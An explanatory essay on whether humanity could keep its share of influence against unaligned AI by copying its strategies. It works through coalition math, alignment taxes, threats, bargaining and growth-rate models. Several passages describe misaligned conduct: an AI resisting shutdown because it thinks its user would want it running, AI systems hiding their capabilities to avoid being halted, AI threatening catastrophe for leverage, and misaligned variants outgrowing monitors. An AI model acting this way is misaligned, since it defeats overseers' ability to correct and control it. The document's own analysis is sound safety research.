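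A majority of 60 out of 100 nearly equal players could take the whole prize, but 31 of the 60 could then expel the other 29 and keep it. If the players foresee this, those at risk of expulsion won't join. A coalition of 63, however, could form and last. These exact numbers depend on every player knowing everyone else's power and reasoning many steps ahead, which is a strong assumption for 100 players.

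Requiring a larger majority for expulsions can remove a weaker member's protection. Suppose A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Under simple majority rule, B would refuse to join C in expelling A, because C would then have 56 percent of the remaining power and would expel B. If expulsion instead requires more than 60 percent of the power, B and C can still expel A with their combined 75 percent, but C can't expel B afterward, so B can safely take part.

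The assumption that members share the prize according to their power has some empirical support. Acemoglu and colleagues cite several studies that find parties in coalition governments get cabinet posts roughly in proportion to their seats in parliament. The assumption that promises can't bind is more important for the results. If D, with its full power of 10, could commit to giving C half the prize, C would get more than the 5/12 it gets with A and B, and D would get half instead of nothing. But C has no reason to believe that promise if nothing can enforce it.

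## Which constraints on AI systems break the copying argument

Copying works only if a group in the majority can do whatever an equally large group in the minority can do. In a symmetric game, the rules ensure this. Nothing ensures it when the minority is an AI system with aims of its own and the majority consists of people who rely on other AI systems to act for them. (A majority here means the holders of more than half of all resources.)

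### Ninety-nine groups against one

Christiano imagines that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with people's, controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the rest. The people divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each can expect to end up with as much of it, so people keep 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future. This argument is Taylor's theorem with 99 copying groups and no spare players.

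The copying argument works only if the strategy-stealing assumption is true. This assumption says that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use, people with similar resources have an analogous one that gains them as much flexible influence.

The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run. An AI that wants only paperclips, the field's standard example of a pointless goal, doesn't need this flexibility and can immediately commit every mine and factory to making them. The blog post *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives a reason why people's disadvantage may not matter much. An AI that turns its resources into paperclips has stopped competing, so if people carelessly gave it 10 percent of everything, they would lose only that 10 percent. They could lose the rest only to plans that increase the AI's power, and most such plans would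 be useful to anyone.

Christiano adds that people today gain influence largely by acquiring resources. An AI working for people could follow the same business plan as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different account. Some strategies depend on finding partners who share one's values. A group can copy these only if its own values are at least as common, so a majority can copy a minority but not the reverse. Other strategies may have no counterpart. For example, in a parliament with obscure rules, a manoeuvre might help one cause and no other, so the remaining groups would have to set up a different parliament. Christiano says he has no clean argument for the assumption but finds it plausible enough to start from.

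Unlike Taylor's majority, people wouldn't have to know their rival's strategy. Christiano explained to the computer scientist Wei Dai that people's AI systems would use whatever method the rival used to find its plan, and so find an equally good plan themselves, rather than watch the rival and imitate it. A drug company that waits to see a competitor's patent is too late to copy the drug, but with equally good researchers it might have patented the drug first. Secrecy and speed are therefore less of a problem for Christiano's assumption than for literal copying. But unlike the original strategy-stealing argument, which is about board games, Christiano's can't rely on both sides having the same moves.

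He lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. A reviewer with the username TurnTrout called the list a "grab-bag", and it is easier to follow if the failures are grouped by what they change in the game.

### Strategies that people can't use

Christiano considers AI alignment the most important case. Suppose developers can build very capable AI systems, but every such system ends up wanting paperclips. Building one then helps only people who want paperclips. This gives the minority who want them an option that the majority lacks, no matter how many groups join the majority.

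*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* distinguishes between failing to understand a rival's plan and being unable to carry it out. Suppose a small hedge fund earns high returns with a machine-learning model. A larger competitor that learns this gains little if it has no machine-learning engineers. If it also had the small fund's source code and data, it could run the model without such engineers. A very capable competitor might need only the description "make money". Less capable copiers need more detail, so the post suggests that interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI systems, could help people by describing the systems' strategies in enough detail to use.

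Some values may also be easier to pursue through organisations. If large groups of people work together best when they aim at something measurable, such as quarterly profit, values that are hard to measure lose influence. Christiano worries less about this than about AI, because organisations still depend on people. A company with 10,000 employees may be smarter than any individual, but it uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends. He thinks bureaucracies are much worse than people or companies at defending themselves, even though they may seem to have escaped anyone's control.

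Persuasion could favour some values too. It might be easier to convince people to make the universe as complex as possible than to convince them of something subtler. Those who hold the simple view can then gain influence by arguing for it, and the others can't copy them. Christiano, who credits Dai with this point, is often willing to defer to people who have changed their minds after hearing good arguments, but not if someone found the argument by a brute-force search for whatever would convince people. The copying argument could start to fail in this way before AI systems become very powerful.

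In the past, people with specific wishes for the distant future mostly failed because later generations wanted different things. A sixteenth-century noble who trusted his descendants to be wiser only had to wait and help prevent disasters, but one with precise demands had no comparable plan. Christiano considers this the most important historical failure of strategy stealing. He worries about it perhaps ten times less than about other changes in values, partly because every generation has benefited from an earlier one giving way.

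Scruples can also remove options. If people strongly object to the most effective ways of gaining resources, an agent without such objections gains an advantage, unless the majority agrees to suppress it. Dai suggested to Christiano that an AI might choose a method that causes great suffering, for instance in the computer processes it runs, so that its rivals would refuse to copy the method. Christiano wasn't sure this was possible.

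### When the same resources achieve less

In other cases, people have the same options as the AI, but their resources count for less. One can calculate the effect by treating this as a smaller budget for people.

Christiano gives the example of an AI with 1 percent of all resources that spends everything on influencing the future, while people spend only a tenth of their 99 percent on it. The AI then spends 1 unit and people spend 9.9. If influence is proportional to spending, the AI gets 1/10.9, or 9.2 percent, instead of 1 percent. The copying argument gives 10 percent, which is Christiano's own figure, because a group of people now needs 10 percent of all resources to match the AI. People have enough for nine such groups, with 9 percent left over, so they can secure nine tenths of the influence. In a Blotto contest with enough battlefields, the AI's share rises from 0.5 to 5 percent.

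An *alignment tax* has a similar effect. This is the effectiveness lost by making an AI system do what its principals want. For example, a system that waits for human approval may get less done with the same computers. If people have 60 percent of the resources and the tax is one third, their 60 units do only as much as the other side's 40. In Blotto, their share falls from two thirds to a half.

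More generally, suppose the majority holds a fraction p of all resources, and each of its units does e times as much as one of the minority's. Its part of the effective total is

ep/(ep + 1 − p),

and the two sides are equal when e = (1 − p)/p. The following worked example applies this to several majorities.

| Majority's part of all resources | Effective part if a third is lost | Effective part if nine tenths is lost | Loss that makes the sides equal |
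|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 44.9% | 10.9% | 18% |
| 60% | 50% | 13.0% | 33% |
| 75% | 66.7% | 23.1% | 67% |
| 90% | 85.7% | 47.4% | 89% |
| 99% | 98.5% | 90.8% | 99% |

The effects of separate losses multiply. If people hold 75 percent of the resources, spend half of them on the long term, and lose a fifth of that half to an alignment tax, they have 75 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 30 effective units against the other side's 25. Their advantage shrinks from 3:1 to 6:5.

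The copying guarantee changes in jumps, so a small tax can lower it a lot or not at all. With 75 units against 25, even a 1 percent tax leaves people with two full copying groups instead of three, and their guarantee drops from 75 to 66⅔ percent. With 60 units against 40, they have only one group, so a 30 percent tax doesn't lower their guarantee of 50 percent, but a tax of more than a third reduces it to zero.

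These calculations assume that quantity can make up for quality. Two AI systems that each work at half speed may replace one fast system, but ten mediocre chess players working together don't play as well as a champion. If a safety measure removes an ability altogether, people lose a strategy as well as part of their budget.

A majority may also have to spend resources on things that benefit everyone. In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden points out that a small group gains as much as a large one when the world avoids a catastrophe, but has less reason to contribute. If preventing one takes 10 units and the side with 60 provides them all, it has 50 units left against the other side's 40. Its share falls from 60 to 55.6 percent, but would have stayed at 60 percent if both sides had contributed in proportion to their resources.

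Christiano thinks that caring more about the future gives an unaligned AI only a one-time advantage, which a majority could take back, for instance by taxing savers. Dai found this too glib, because people might on reflection wish they had cared much more about the long term, and they could still lose much of the future's value through a one-time loss. Christiano replied that he also worries about people neglecting the future, particularly by giving resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Such a gift changes the gap between the two sides by twice its size, since it weakens one and strengthens the other. If people have 60 units and the AI has 40, a gift of 10 makes them equal.

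### Coordinating the groups

The argument with 99 groups requires each group to use its resources as well as a single agent would. Some AI systems may have aims that are easy to write down, which would let several of them agree on an explicit compromise and pool everything they have. People who want to keep their options open can't specify in advance what their joint resources are for, so they need some way of governing those resources. Christiano describes a possible outcome in which the unaligned AI systems form one very efficient coalition and people fail to form 99 like it.

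Christiano thinks that people have adequate solutions. They can divide the proceeds of a joint project fairly and negotiate about their use later, or give members a vote to block certain uses. They can also hold a lottery. Suppose ten groups have one unit each, but a project works well only if a single group controls all ten. Each group puts in its unit, and a random draw decides which group gets control. Each has a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten units, so its expected influence stays the same. Groups that prefer a certain unit to a small chance of ten will stay out, though, and the losers have to respect the result. Christiano adds that groups can put off the draw and bargain before they know who will win. He expects such arrangements to work best among people who trust one another and want similar things. Dai doubts that coordination will be easy even in the long run, and mentions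 the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard.

If poor coordination only wastes resources, the last column of the table shows how much a majority can waste and still have more than the AI. People with 90 percent of the resources could waste most of them, but people with 55 percent would fall behind if they lost a fifth of theirs. A split is more dangerous than waste, because if people with 60 units divide into two hostile camps of 30, an AI with 40 becomes the strongest of three competitors.

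### Having more to protect

An AI that acts for people will try to keep them alive, both because they want to live and because they need time to work out what else they want. An AI that cares only about paperclips could exploit this by threatening to release an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems on which people depend. Christiano attributes the problem to the goal itself, since "do what this person wants" is a simple instruction only while the person is there to consult. He notes that machines are also vulnerable because they depend on complex infrastructure, so either side could have the advantage. As a last resort, people could go into cold storage until it was safe to revive them. He thinks this could work, but that most people would hate it and that it will almost certainly not be necessary.

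Paarporn and Marden's game, in which a defender must protect every target, suggests that a large budget advantage doesn't reliably protect a side that is vulnerable in many places. With 99 percent of the combined budget, the defender keeps ten targets safe about 95 percent of the time, but a hundred targets just under 50 percent of the time. The game is harsher on the defender than most real situations, because a single breach is fatal and the attacker has nothing to lose.

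People can also be manipulated. If an AI's goal is whatever Paul wants, an attacker can change what Paul wants instead of killing him. People could defend themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions. Christiano expects many to find that a greater sacrifice than physical isolation from danger, and some may refuse to make it.

Two of the remaining failures arise because the total isn't fixed. One side may threaten to destroy what both sides value, or be more willing to risk losing it. The last concerns influence over simulated civilisations, and Christiano doesn't think it's clear that this breaks the assumption.

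### Following users' wishes and keeping up with rivals

Dai's main objection in the discussion with Christiano concerns *corrigible* AI systems, which cooperate when people try to correct them or switch them off. Such a system would respect its user's decisions even when they were mistaken. Dai argues that it would therefore do much worse than a system that knew what the user ultimately wanted and pursued it with superhuman planning. Unaligned AI systems could also exploit the user's mistakes. A common mistake would be to reject a subtle plan because the user did not understand it. Dai compares the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman program. The player may realise that the program is getting the better position, but can do nothing about it except hand every move to another program that simply plays to win.

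Christiano replied that he had in mind much broader instructions than an order to start a car company because car companies are profitable. The user would ask the AI to make money and keep the user in control of the business or, better still, to acquire flexible influence. If they both understood that rivals were gathering more useful resources, the AI would serve the user best by gathering the same ones.

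Dai suspected that the argument relied on two different meanings of a user's wishes. Elsewhere, Christiano had described systems that follow narrow wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday or fixing one bug without introducing another. These seem safe because they leave little to the AI's judgement. An AI told to acquire flexible influence can compete, but only because it decides almost everything itself. Christiano answered that the narrow systems were only a step in training. The system that people eventually used would learn from an even smarter AI that had all the information unaligned AI systems have about which resources are useful. He also explained that he was using "a user's wishes" to mean what the user would want after careful reflection.

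This led Dai to worry that an AI might decide its user, on reflection, would want it to keep running, and then resist when the user tried to switch it off. Christiano agreed that people might want to make AI systems corrigible in every case, as a precaution, even if reflection didn't favour it. He didn't have time to continue, and the two never settled the question.

Their disagreement is partly about how to divide decisions between people and AI. Keeping decisions for themselves may slow people down, which adds to the alignment tax, but delegating them requires the AI to judge correctly what people would want, and people may be unable to check whether it has. Christiano's answer avoids most of the tax, but only if alignment works very well. A large majority could instead keep many decisions in its own hands. With 99 percent of the resources, people could work at a tenth of the AI's efficiency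 and still have about 91 percent of the effective total. With 60 percent, they would lose their majority if their effectiveness fell by a third.

### How good an approximation it is

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough that people can reason as if it were, and then examine the risk from each failure. On the forum, 23 visitors estimated the probability that he was right about this, with answers from 5 to 75 percent and a median of 28. These respondents were self-selected, so the result shows only that many interested readers were sceptical.

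The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes was among them, and answered 20 percent. He accepts that people would keep their share if the assumption were true, and he agrees with much of the list of failures, but he draws the opposite conclusion from it, that the assumption is too far from the truth to be a useful starting point. In his view, an unaligned AI could use wars, pandemics and food shortages against people far more easily than people could use them against it. Laws, taboos and disagreements would hold people back, and safety measures might make their own AI systems less capable.

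*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* expresses almost as much doubt that anyone could make the assumption true, since this would require solving many other problems first. The post still describes the idea as useful for thinking about competition, because success often depends on controlling a single resource, and then the right strategy is obvious without copying anyone.

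Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, instead questions whether people would start with most of the resources. In his comment on Christiano's post, he agrees that people would probably keep 99 percent of the resources if they started with that share, had solved alignment and weren't fighting among themselves. But in the scenarios that worry him most, people deploy AI systems without having solved alignment, and unaligned systems end up with most of the resources. He can imagine the situation Christiano describes arising if people had mostly solved alignment and someone then created an unaligned AI by accident or out of malice.

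Dai has since argued that copying can fail even for agents who care only about outcomes. A technological race can end with everyone losing, and a side that minds this less can take risks that a more cautious side isn't willing to copy. Ryan Greenblatt, whose use of the assumption Dai had criticised, replied that the total would be nearly fixed for people who care mainly about long-run resources if alignment were almost completely solved. He allows for a few exceptions, such as a physical process that could destroy everything. But even with a fixed total, the assumption would still fail in most of the ways Christiano lists. For example, an AI that people can't align or an argument that spreads too easily would still break the symmetry.

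### Applying the idea to a single AI system

Dai suggested to Christiano that people often treat the assumption as a goal, and Christiano agreed that the goal should have its own name. In *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger turns this goal into a property of a training method. A method is compatible with strategy stealing if the systems it produces are about equally good at pursuing any goal people might give them.

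Hubinger's example is Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who wants the company to make money but presumably also wants his family to be safe and the world to be doing well. Suppose he has an AI that tries to do whatever he asks but is much better at making money than at improving the world. He might give it a great deal of power in order to make money, without realising that this will come at the expense of his other aims. Even if he did realise it, competition with companies that use similar systems might leave him little choice. This can happen without any unaligned AI, because the conflict is among one person's own values and the outcome favours those that are easy to measure. Hubinger thinks that the training methods in use when he wrote had this bias.

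To compare performance on different goals, he uses a measure of *optimization power* based on an idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Take all possible actions and rank them by how well they serve a goal. Then find the fraction q for which a random choice from the top q of the ranking does as well as the AI system. The system's optimization power is log₂(1/q) bits, so each additional bit means choosing from a group half as large. (Hubinger defines q as the smallest fraction that does at least as well as the system. It should be the largest, because choosing from a smaller top group is always at least as good.)

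Suppose an AI raises Google's profits as well as a random choice from the best millionth of all actions would, or about 20 bits. It improves the world only as well as a random choice from the best thousandth, or about 10 bits. Hubinger's definition requires the standard deviation of these numbers, across all the goals people might have, to be small. For these two goals it is 5 bits, so the system would do badly. Ranking the actions makes easy and hard goals comparable, since reaching the top thousandth is equally impressive for both.

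The ranking gives more weight to simple actions than to complicated ones. This is a problem if a training method treats all goals alike but writes the goal into each system's code. A system with a complicated goal would then seem more powerful only because its code was longer. One commenter proposed correcting for the length of the goal's description.

Hubinger's version is useful even if a single AI system, or many copies of one, does most of the world's work and there are no rival groups to compare. But it covers only one way copying can fail. A system that passed the test perfectly could still serve people who spend little on the future or are easy to threaten.

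### Stopping the minority instead of copying it

Christiano doesn't think a large majority would have to rely on copying in practice, because it could stop a minority from doing something harmful. For example, people don't need to make a plague of their own if they can prevent an AI from making one. Mainly the majority has this option, so the asymmetry here favours it.

Stopping the AI requires more of the majority than copying does. Ninety-nine groups can each follow a good plan without making joint decisions or knowing that the AI is hostile, or even that it exists. To stop the AI, they have to find out what it is doing early enough and agree on a response. An AI that expected this would have good reason to hide until they could no longer stop it. The groups might also hesitate to create a power strong enough to stop anyone, since it could later turn on some of them, as in the coalitions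 that Acemoglu and colleagues study.

In his exchange with Christiano, Dai concludes that people should try something else if the assumption can't be made true, or if acting on it wouldn't get them most of what they want. They could seek a large enough lead to prevent unaligned AI from arising, or persuade the world's governments to prevent it together. Either would use resources people could otherwise spend on competing. If people with 60 units spend 25 on surveillance and an AI with 40 escapes it anyway, they have 35 left, less than the AI has.

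## Threats and unequal growth

The copying argument assumes that nobody can destroy the contested resource and that budgets stay the same. A small group that can destroy the resource, or whose budget grows faster than everyone else's, may end up with far more than its proportional share. This can happen even if each person's AI system does exactly what that person wants.

### A threat to destroy everything

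Christiano gives the example of a group that holds 1 percent of all resources and threatens to destroy everything unless the others agree to an even split. How much the group can extract depends on the *disagreement point*, which is what each side would have if they failed to agree.

The *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard prediction of such deals, is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. Suppose each side values resources in proportion to the amount it gets. If the group's share is x and disagreement would leave the group with d₁ and the majority with d₂, they maximise

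(x − d₁)(1 − x − d₂),

which gives x = d₁ + (1 − d₁ − d₂)/2. Each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal saves.

- If disagreement leaves each side with what it already had, a deal saves nothing and the split stays at 99 to 1.
- If disagreement leaves both sides with nothing, a deal saves everything and each side gets half.

If a group that starts with 1 percent of the total would carry out its threat of destruction only with probability c, it gets 1 + 49c percent. If that probability is 10 percent, the group gets 5.9 percent.

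The majority does worse if its members are averse to risk. Suppose they value their share by its square root, so that a guaranteed quarter of everything is worth as much to them as an even chance of getting all of it. If the opposing group still values resources in proportion to the amount, and disagreement leaves both sides with nothing, the opposing group gets two thirds.

### Why the majority can't copy the threat

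A group with a small share has much less to lose by making a threat than the majority does. Suppose a group with 1 percent of the resource demands half and commits itself to destroying everything if refused. It risks 1 percent to gain another 49, so it comes out ahead on average if the majority gives in more than 2 percent of the time. If the majority made the same threat to get the last 1 percent, it would risk 99 percent to gain 1, and would need to succeed more than 99 percent of the time.

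The majority could try copying more literally, with 99 groups each threatening to destroy everything. If 100 separate parties would all get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution gives each of them 1 percent, so the majority would again have 99 percent. But each group would have to be willing to destroy what the other 98 have in a dispute over its own share. People who value the total wouldn't do this, and if they bargain as one side, the Nash solution gives them half.

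It would also be extremely dangerous. If all 100 groups committed to demanding half, at least 98 would not get it, and everything would be lost. Every group would still expect the same share, as the copying proof requires, but the shares would add up to zero instead of 1.

### Commitment and recklessness

Once the majority has refused, the group would lose its own 1 percent and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so the threat works only if the majority believes the group would do it anyway. If the group makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand for half of everything, the majority does better to refuse unless it thinks the chance of destruction is above 49.5 percent. For a demand of 10 percent, the threshold is only 9.1 percent, so a group whose threat is less credible should demand less.

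AI systems may be better than people at making such commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, suggests that an AI could hand a negotiation to a subordinate system bound by instructions that others can inspect. This could help two sides cooperate, but it could also commit them to incompatible demands. In the Center's example, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before either checks what the other has done.

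An agent that doesn't mind destruction can credibly threaten it without committing to it in advance. If destruction is worth as much to the group as having 30 percent of all resources, then d₁, the group's payoff if bargaining fails, is 0.3, and the group gets 65 percent in the Nash solution.

### Refusing, preventing and limiting the damage

The majority can adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, which removes the reason to make them, provided the other side knows about the policy and cares about what it would lose. The policy has to be very firm against a small group, which gains from threatening if its chance of success is above 2 percent. A group with 40 percent of the resources has more to lose and would need an 80 percent chance.

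Giving in to a threat can look reasonable in any single case. In one test in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepted a split worth 40 points in total, although it had pointed out one worth 42, because its counterpart threatened to walk away and leave them with 10. Refusing fails if the threatener has already committed itself to carrying out the threat, and the majority then loses everything.

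Prevention avoids that risk and doesn't have to be perfect. If the majority cuts the group's chance of being able to carry out its threat from 100 to 10 percent, the group's share in the Nash solution falls from 50 to 5.9 percent. But prevention may have to reach everywhere. A commenter on a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of space that an agent with few resources might be able to trigger from anywhere.

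A *safe Pareto improvement* limits the damage when bargaining fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes it as a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, they might agree to accept the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

Another example is a *surrogate goal*. An owner could design an AI to care slightly more about protecting a worthless statue than a power station, and to make the same concessions for either. An extortionist would then do better to threaten the statue, and if the talks failed, only the statue would be lost. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) uses a version in which the AI cares equally about both, and stresses that the threatener must believe the AI cares about the surrogate.

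Such arrangements can backfire if they make the parties bolder. Suppose two sides each choose between demanding 60 percent and accepting less. If only one demands 60 percent, the other gets 40. If neither does, they split evenly, and if both do, everything is destroyed. In equilibrium, each side demands 60 percent one time in five, so both demand it 4 percent of the time, and each side averages 48 percent.

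Now suppose that after a collision each side gets 40 percent, the same as if it had given in. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies a safety net of this kind for agents that can inspect one another's programs. If the two sides demand 60 percent as rarely as before, their average shares rise to 49.6 percent. But a collision is now no worse than giving in, so each side does better by always demanding 60, and both then always end up with 40. The Center therefore considers requiring each agent to demand only what it would have demanded if it knew the other side wouldn't take part. Whether agents need to meet this condition is an open question.

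Even a safe Pareto improvement that works perfectly doesn't restore the majority's 99 percent share. The Center's main examples deliberately preserve each side's bargaining power, so the 1 percent group still gets half, and the majority gains only a smaller risk of losing everything.

### When one side grows faster

A minority can also overtake a majority without threatening anybody. Suppose it starts with a share s₀ of all resources, and its resources grow at a rate g percentage points higher than the majority's. With continuous compounding, the ratio of its resources to the majority's is multiplied by e^(gt) after t years, so its share is

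s(t) = s₀e^(gt)/(s₀e^(gt) + 1 − s₀).

The time a faster-growing minority takes to catch up depends only on its starting share, s₀, and the difference between the two sides' annual growth rates, g. The two sides are equal after ln((1 − s₀)/s₀)/g years, where g is a decimal. A minority that starts with 1 percent reaches parity in about 92 years if its growth rate is 5 percentage points higher, and in about 23 years if it is 20 points higher.

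| Majority's part of all resources | Years to parity, 5-point difference | Years to parity, 20-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4 | 1 |
| 60% | 8 | 2 |
| 75% | 22 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 44 | 11 |
| 99% | 92 | 23 |

With a 5-point difference, a 1 percent group takes 48 years to reach 10 percent. A majority that waits until then to worry has used up more than half of the time before parity. After parity, the group needs another 92 years to reach 99 percent.

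A lasting difference in growth is therefore worse than a one-time loss of effective budget. If a 99 percent majority loses nine tenths of its resources once, its advantage falls from 99:1 to 9.9:1 and stays there. A 5-point growth difference reduces the advantage by the same amount in 46 years and then keeps reducing it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) proves a general version of this result for a model with random shocks, where the share of the fastest-growing type of AI tends to one once policy is fixed.

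Recklessness may be one source of faster growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that competition could reward the companies or countries most willing to take risks, and those most willing to seize newly valuable resources first. Suppose the minority gets its 5-point advantage by skipping precautions, and this creates a 0.5 percent chance each year of destroying everything for both sides. The chance that anything is left after 92 years, when the minority would reach parity, is then 63 percent.

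If the majority copies the minority, adding an equal and independent risk, it keeps 99 percent of whatever survives, but the chance that anything survives falls to 40 percent. Its expected share after 92 years is 39 percent, compared with 32 percent if it stays careful. A majority that cares only about its own share therefore has reason to copy the minority over this period, but one that also values what the minority has may prefer to stay careful and be overtaken.

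### When a majority can lock in its share

Once the two sides have divided all the available resources and each can defend what it holds, growth rates stop mattering and the majority keeps the share it has. If the majority starts with 99 percent and this happens after 20 years, a minority with a growth advantage of 5 percentage points will hold 2.7 percent, and one with a 20-point advantage will hold 36 percent.

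If new resources keep appearing, or if the stronger side can take what the weaker one has, the majority has to keep matching the minority's growth or take some of the minority's resources each year. If the minority's annual growth rate is 5 percentage points higher, the majority has to take 4.95 percent of the minority's holdings a year to maintain a 99 to 1 split, or 3 percent to maintain a 60 to 40 split. It can do this only while it is able to enforce the transfer.

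Signing an agreement early may not solve the problem, because a side whose power is rising can't credibly promise to honour today's terms once it is stronger. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people who can halt the development of a more powerful AI after a first period. They may halt it even if both sides would gain from continuing under fair terms, because the AI can't commit to those terms. Mohseni concludes that a mechanism for binding AI to its commitments is most likely to work if people build it while they still have leverage. A policy of halting any AI that becomes too capable also gives capable systems a reason to hide their abilities, whether or not they are aligned.

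Moderately good alignment can make the problem worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, people halt inefficiently in 65 percent of the situations considered if the AI gives no weight to their welfare, and in 86 percent if it gives a weight of 0.8 out of 1. People already do very well under the first agreement with the more caring AI, so they have more to lose by continuing. Inefficient halts disappear once the weight reaches 0.998.

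### Values that are good at growing

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith asks whether some values have an inherent competitive advantage. He accepts that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive, but AI systems could do the work and still serve human values. To isolate the harder problem, he supposes that they do so without any alignment tax.

Carlsmith separates two kinds of harmful competition. In the first, such as an arms race or a wasteful race to colonise space, all the competitors would prefer to slow down, so they have a reason to make an agreement. The second involves agents with what he calls "locust-like" values, who want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake.

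Suppose the locusts arrive in a new galaxy and can burn all of it to reach the next one 1 percent faster. An AI that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips would hesitate to do this, and would gladly sign a treaty against it. The locusts have no reason to sign, since they want to burn galaxies. A rival can match their speed only by burning galaxies it wanted to use for something else. If it refuses, it arrives about a million years later on a journey of 100 million years.

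Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on this kind of competition. Somebody would have to stop agents with such values from arising or becoming powerful, which might mean limiting space travel, reproduction or new technology. He finds this frightening too, because the attempt could produce a tyranny or a stagnant world. It might also fail, since people who pursue power for other reasons can come to value it for its own sake.

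The commenter who raised vacuum decay doubts that locusts would destroy so much. They put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at about 80 percent, in which case other agents could keep what they hold. On this view, ignoring the locusts completely would lose only about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about warfare in space. Easy defence would also protect whoever arrives first, including locusts, so speed could matter more while galaxies remain unclaimed. The commenter lists a race to launch space probes as a separate danger, because it would put people who want to reflect before acting at a disadvantage.

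Carlsmith concedes that he chose the locusts to make his point. Some possible set of values almost certainly has an advantage over good ones, but the competitors that actually arise may not include the worst case. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, because A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A. But he thinks milder versions of the problem are already familiar, such as a rival willing to lie and steal.

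A locust world might also be less bleak than it sounds. Its inhabitants would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and fight one another, and if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, they would be conscious. An audience member objected that market competition rewards whoever gives people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to what people want in proportion to what they can pay. If those with good values own less and less, markets will serve them less.

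### Bargaining with an AI that needs people less and less

Mohseni models bargaining between people and an increasingly capable AI to ask whether people will stay at least as well off as they were before AI. The two sides divide one unit of resources. The AI makes people's resources more productive, so people need less than the whole unit to be as well off as before. In the paper's illustrative example, they need one third.

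The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people. An AI that doesn't care about people gains only 1 − θ of its full output from their cooperation, so it won't give them a larger share than that. In the example, both sides can gain only if θ is below two thirds. The AI's capability doesn't matter here, because a more capable AI produces proportionally more both with and without people's help.

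Even then, people may get less than they need. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would have without a deal, which could be less than they had before AI, since they might lose a conflict or the AI might outbid them for land and energy. An AI with enough bargaining power will give them no more than what they would have without a deal or what it takes to keep them working, whichever is greater.

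Once the AI is fully independent, people can protect themselves without its goodwill only if they are able to harm it. In the example, they would have to be able to destroy more than a third of its potential output. This reverses Christiano's case, since people are now the ones who need a threat. Their threat weakens as the AI grows. If they can destroy half of the AI's output today and its capability doubles while their ability to do damage stays the same, they will be able to destroy only a quarter.

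Leverage also depends on whether people act together. If several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until the group that supplies it gets no more than it would have without a deal. Mohseni mentions that one way to avoid this is for a coalition to jointly control the supply. The coalition then gets the benefit, and people outside it gain only if it treats them well.

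If people have no leverage, they depend on the AI caring about them. Let κ be the AI's output per unit of resources, measured by its own goal. The least weight it must give to people's welfare, out of 1, is

κx/(κx + b),

where x is the share people need and b is their welfare before AI. In the example, x is 1/3 and b is 0.63, so the required weight is at least 0.84 if κ is 10 and 0.98 if κ is 100. (The exact figures depend on the units in which one measures the two payoffs.)

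This rise towards 1 depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that additional resources become ever more valuable to the AI, relative to their value to people, as it becomes more capable. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of parameters. If the value of the AI's output grew with its capability, 42 percent of them required a weight of 0.9 or more. If it didn't, none did. (These percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities.)

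The other conclusions depend instead on Mohseni's assumptions that AI will come to need people less and that people's ability to inflict losses on it will fall behind its output. The first assumption could be false if new tasks for people keep appearing. An AI that needs nothing people have could also leave them alone, and they would then keep what they had before. Mohseni accepts this, but expects an AI with insatiable goals to want their resources.

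### Competition among AI systems

Mohseni also considers a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave people a share x, and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and then remove a fraction σ of its resources, the misaligned variants' share z changes at the rate

z(1 − z)(x − σq).

This is the equation for unequal growth again, with x − σq as the difference in growth rates. If aligned variants give people 5 percent and nobody punishes misaligned variants, the misaligned ones grow from 1 percent to half of the population in 92 units of time. Monitors who remove half of an offender's resources have to catch at least one offender in ten to stop misaligned variants from spreading.

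If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, detection becomes less likely as misaligned variants spread. If the detection rate starts at 20 percent, sanctions work while misaligned variants make up less than half of the population, but above half they take over. This result assumes that systems that keep more resources grow faster, which might not hold if customers or developers favour the more generous systems strongly enough. Mohseni counts such choices as sanctions.

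*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) gives a reason why an AI might choose not to become more powerful. In the model, a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. An AI that makes paperclips starts with no power and can gain it only by switching on another AI that specialises in acquiring power. But that AI would want resources for its own purposes and would take the paperclip maker's too, so the paperclip maker leaves it off.

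This assumes that an AI can't increase its power by improving itself and can't align the systems it creates. If it can do either, it has no reason to hold back.

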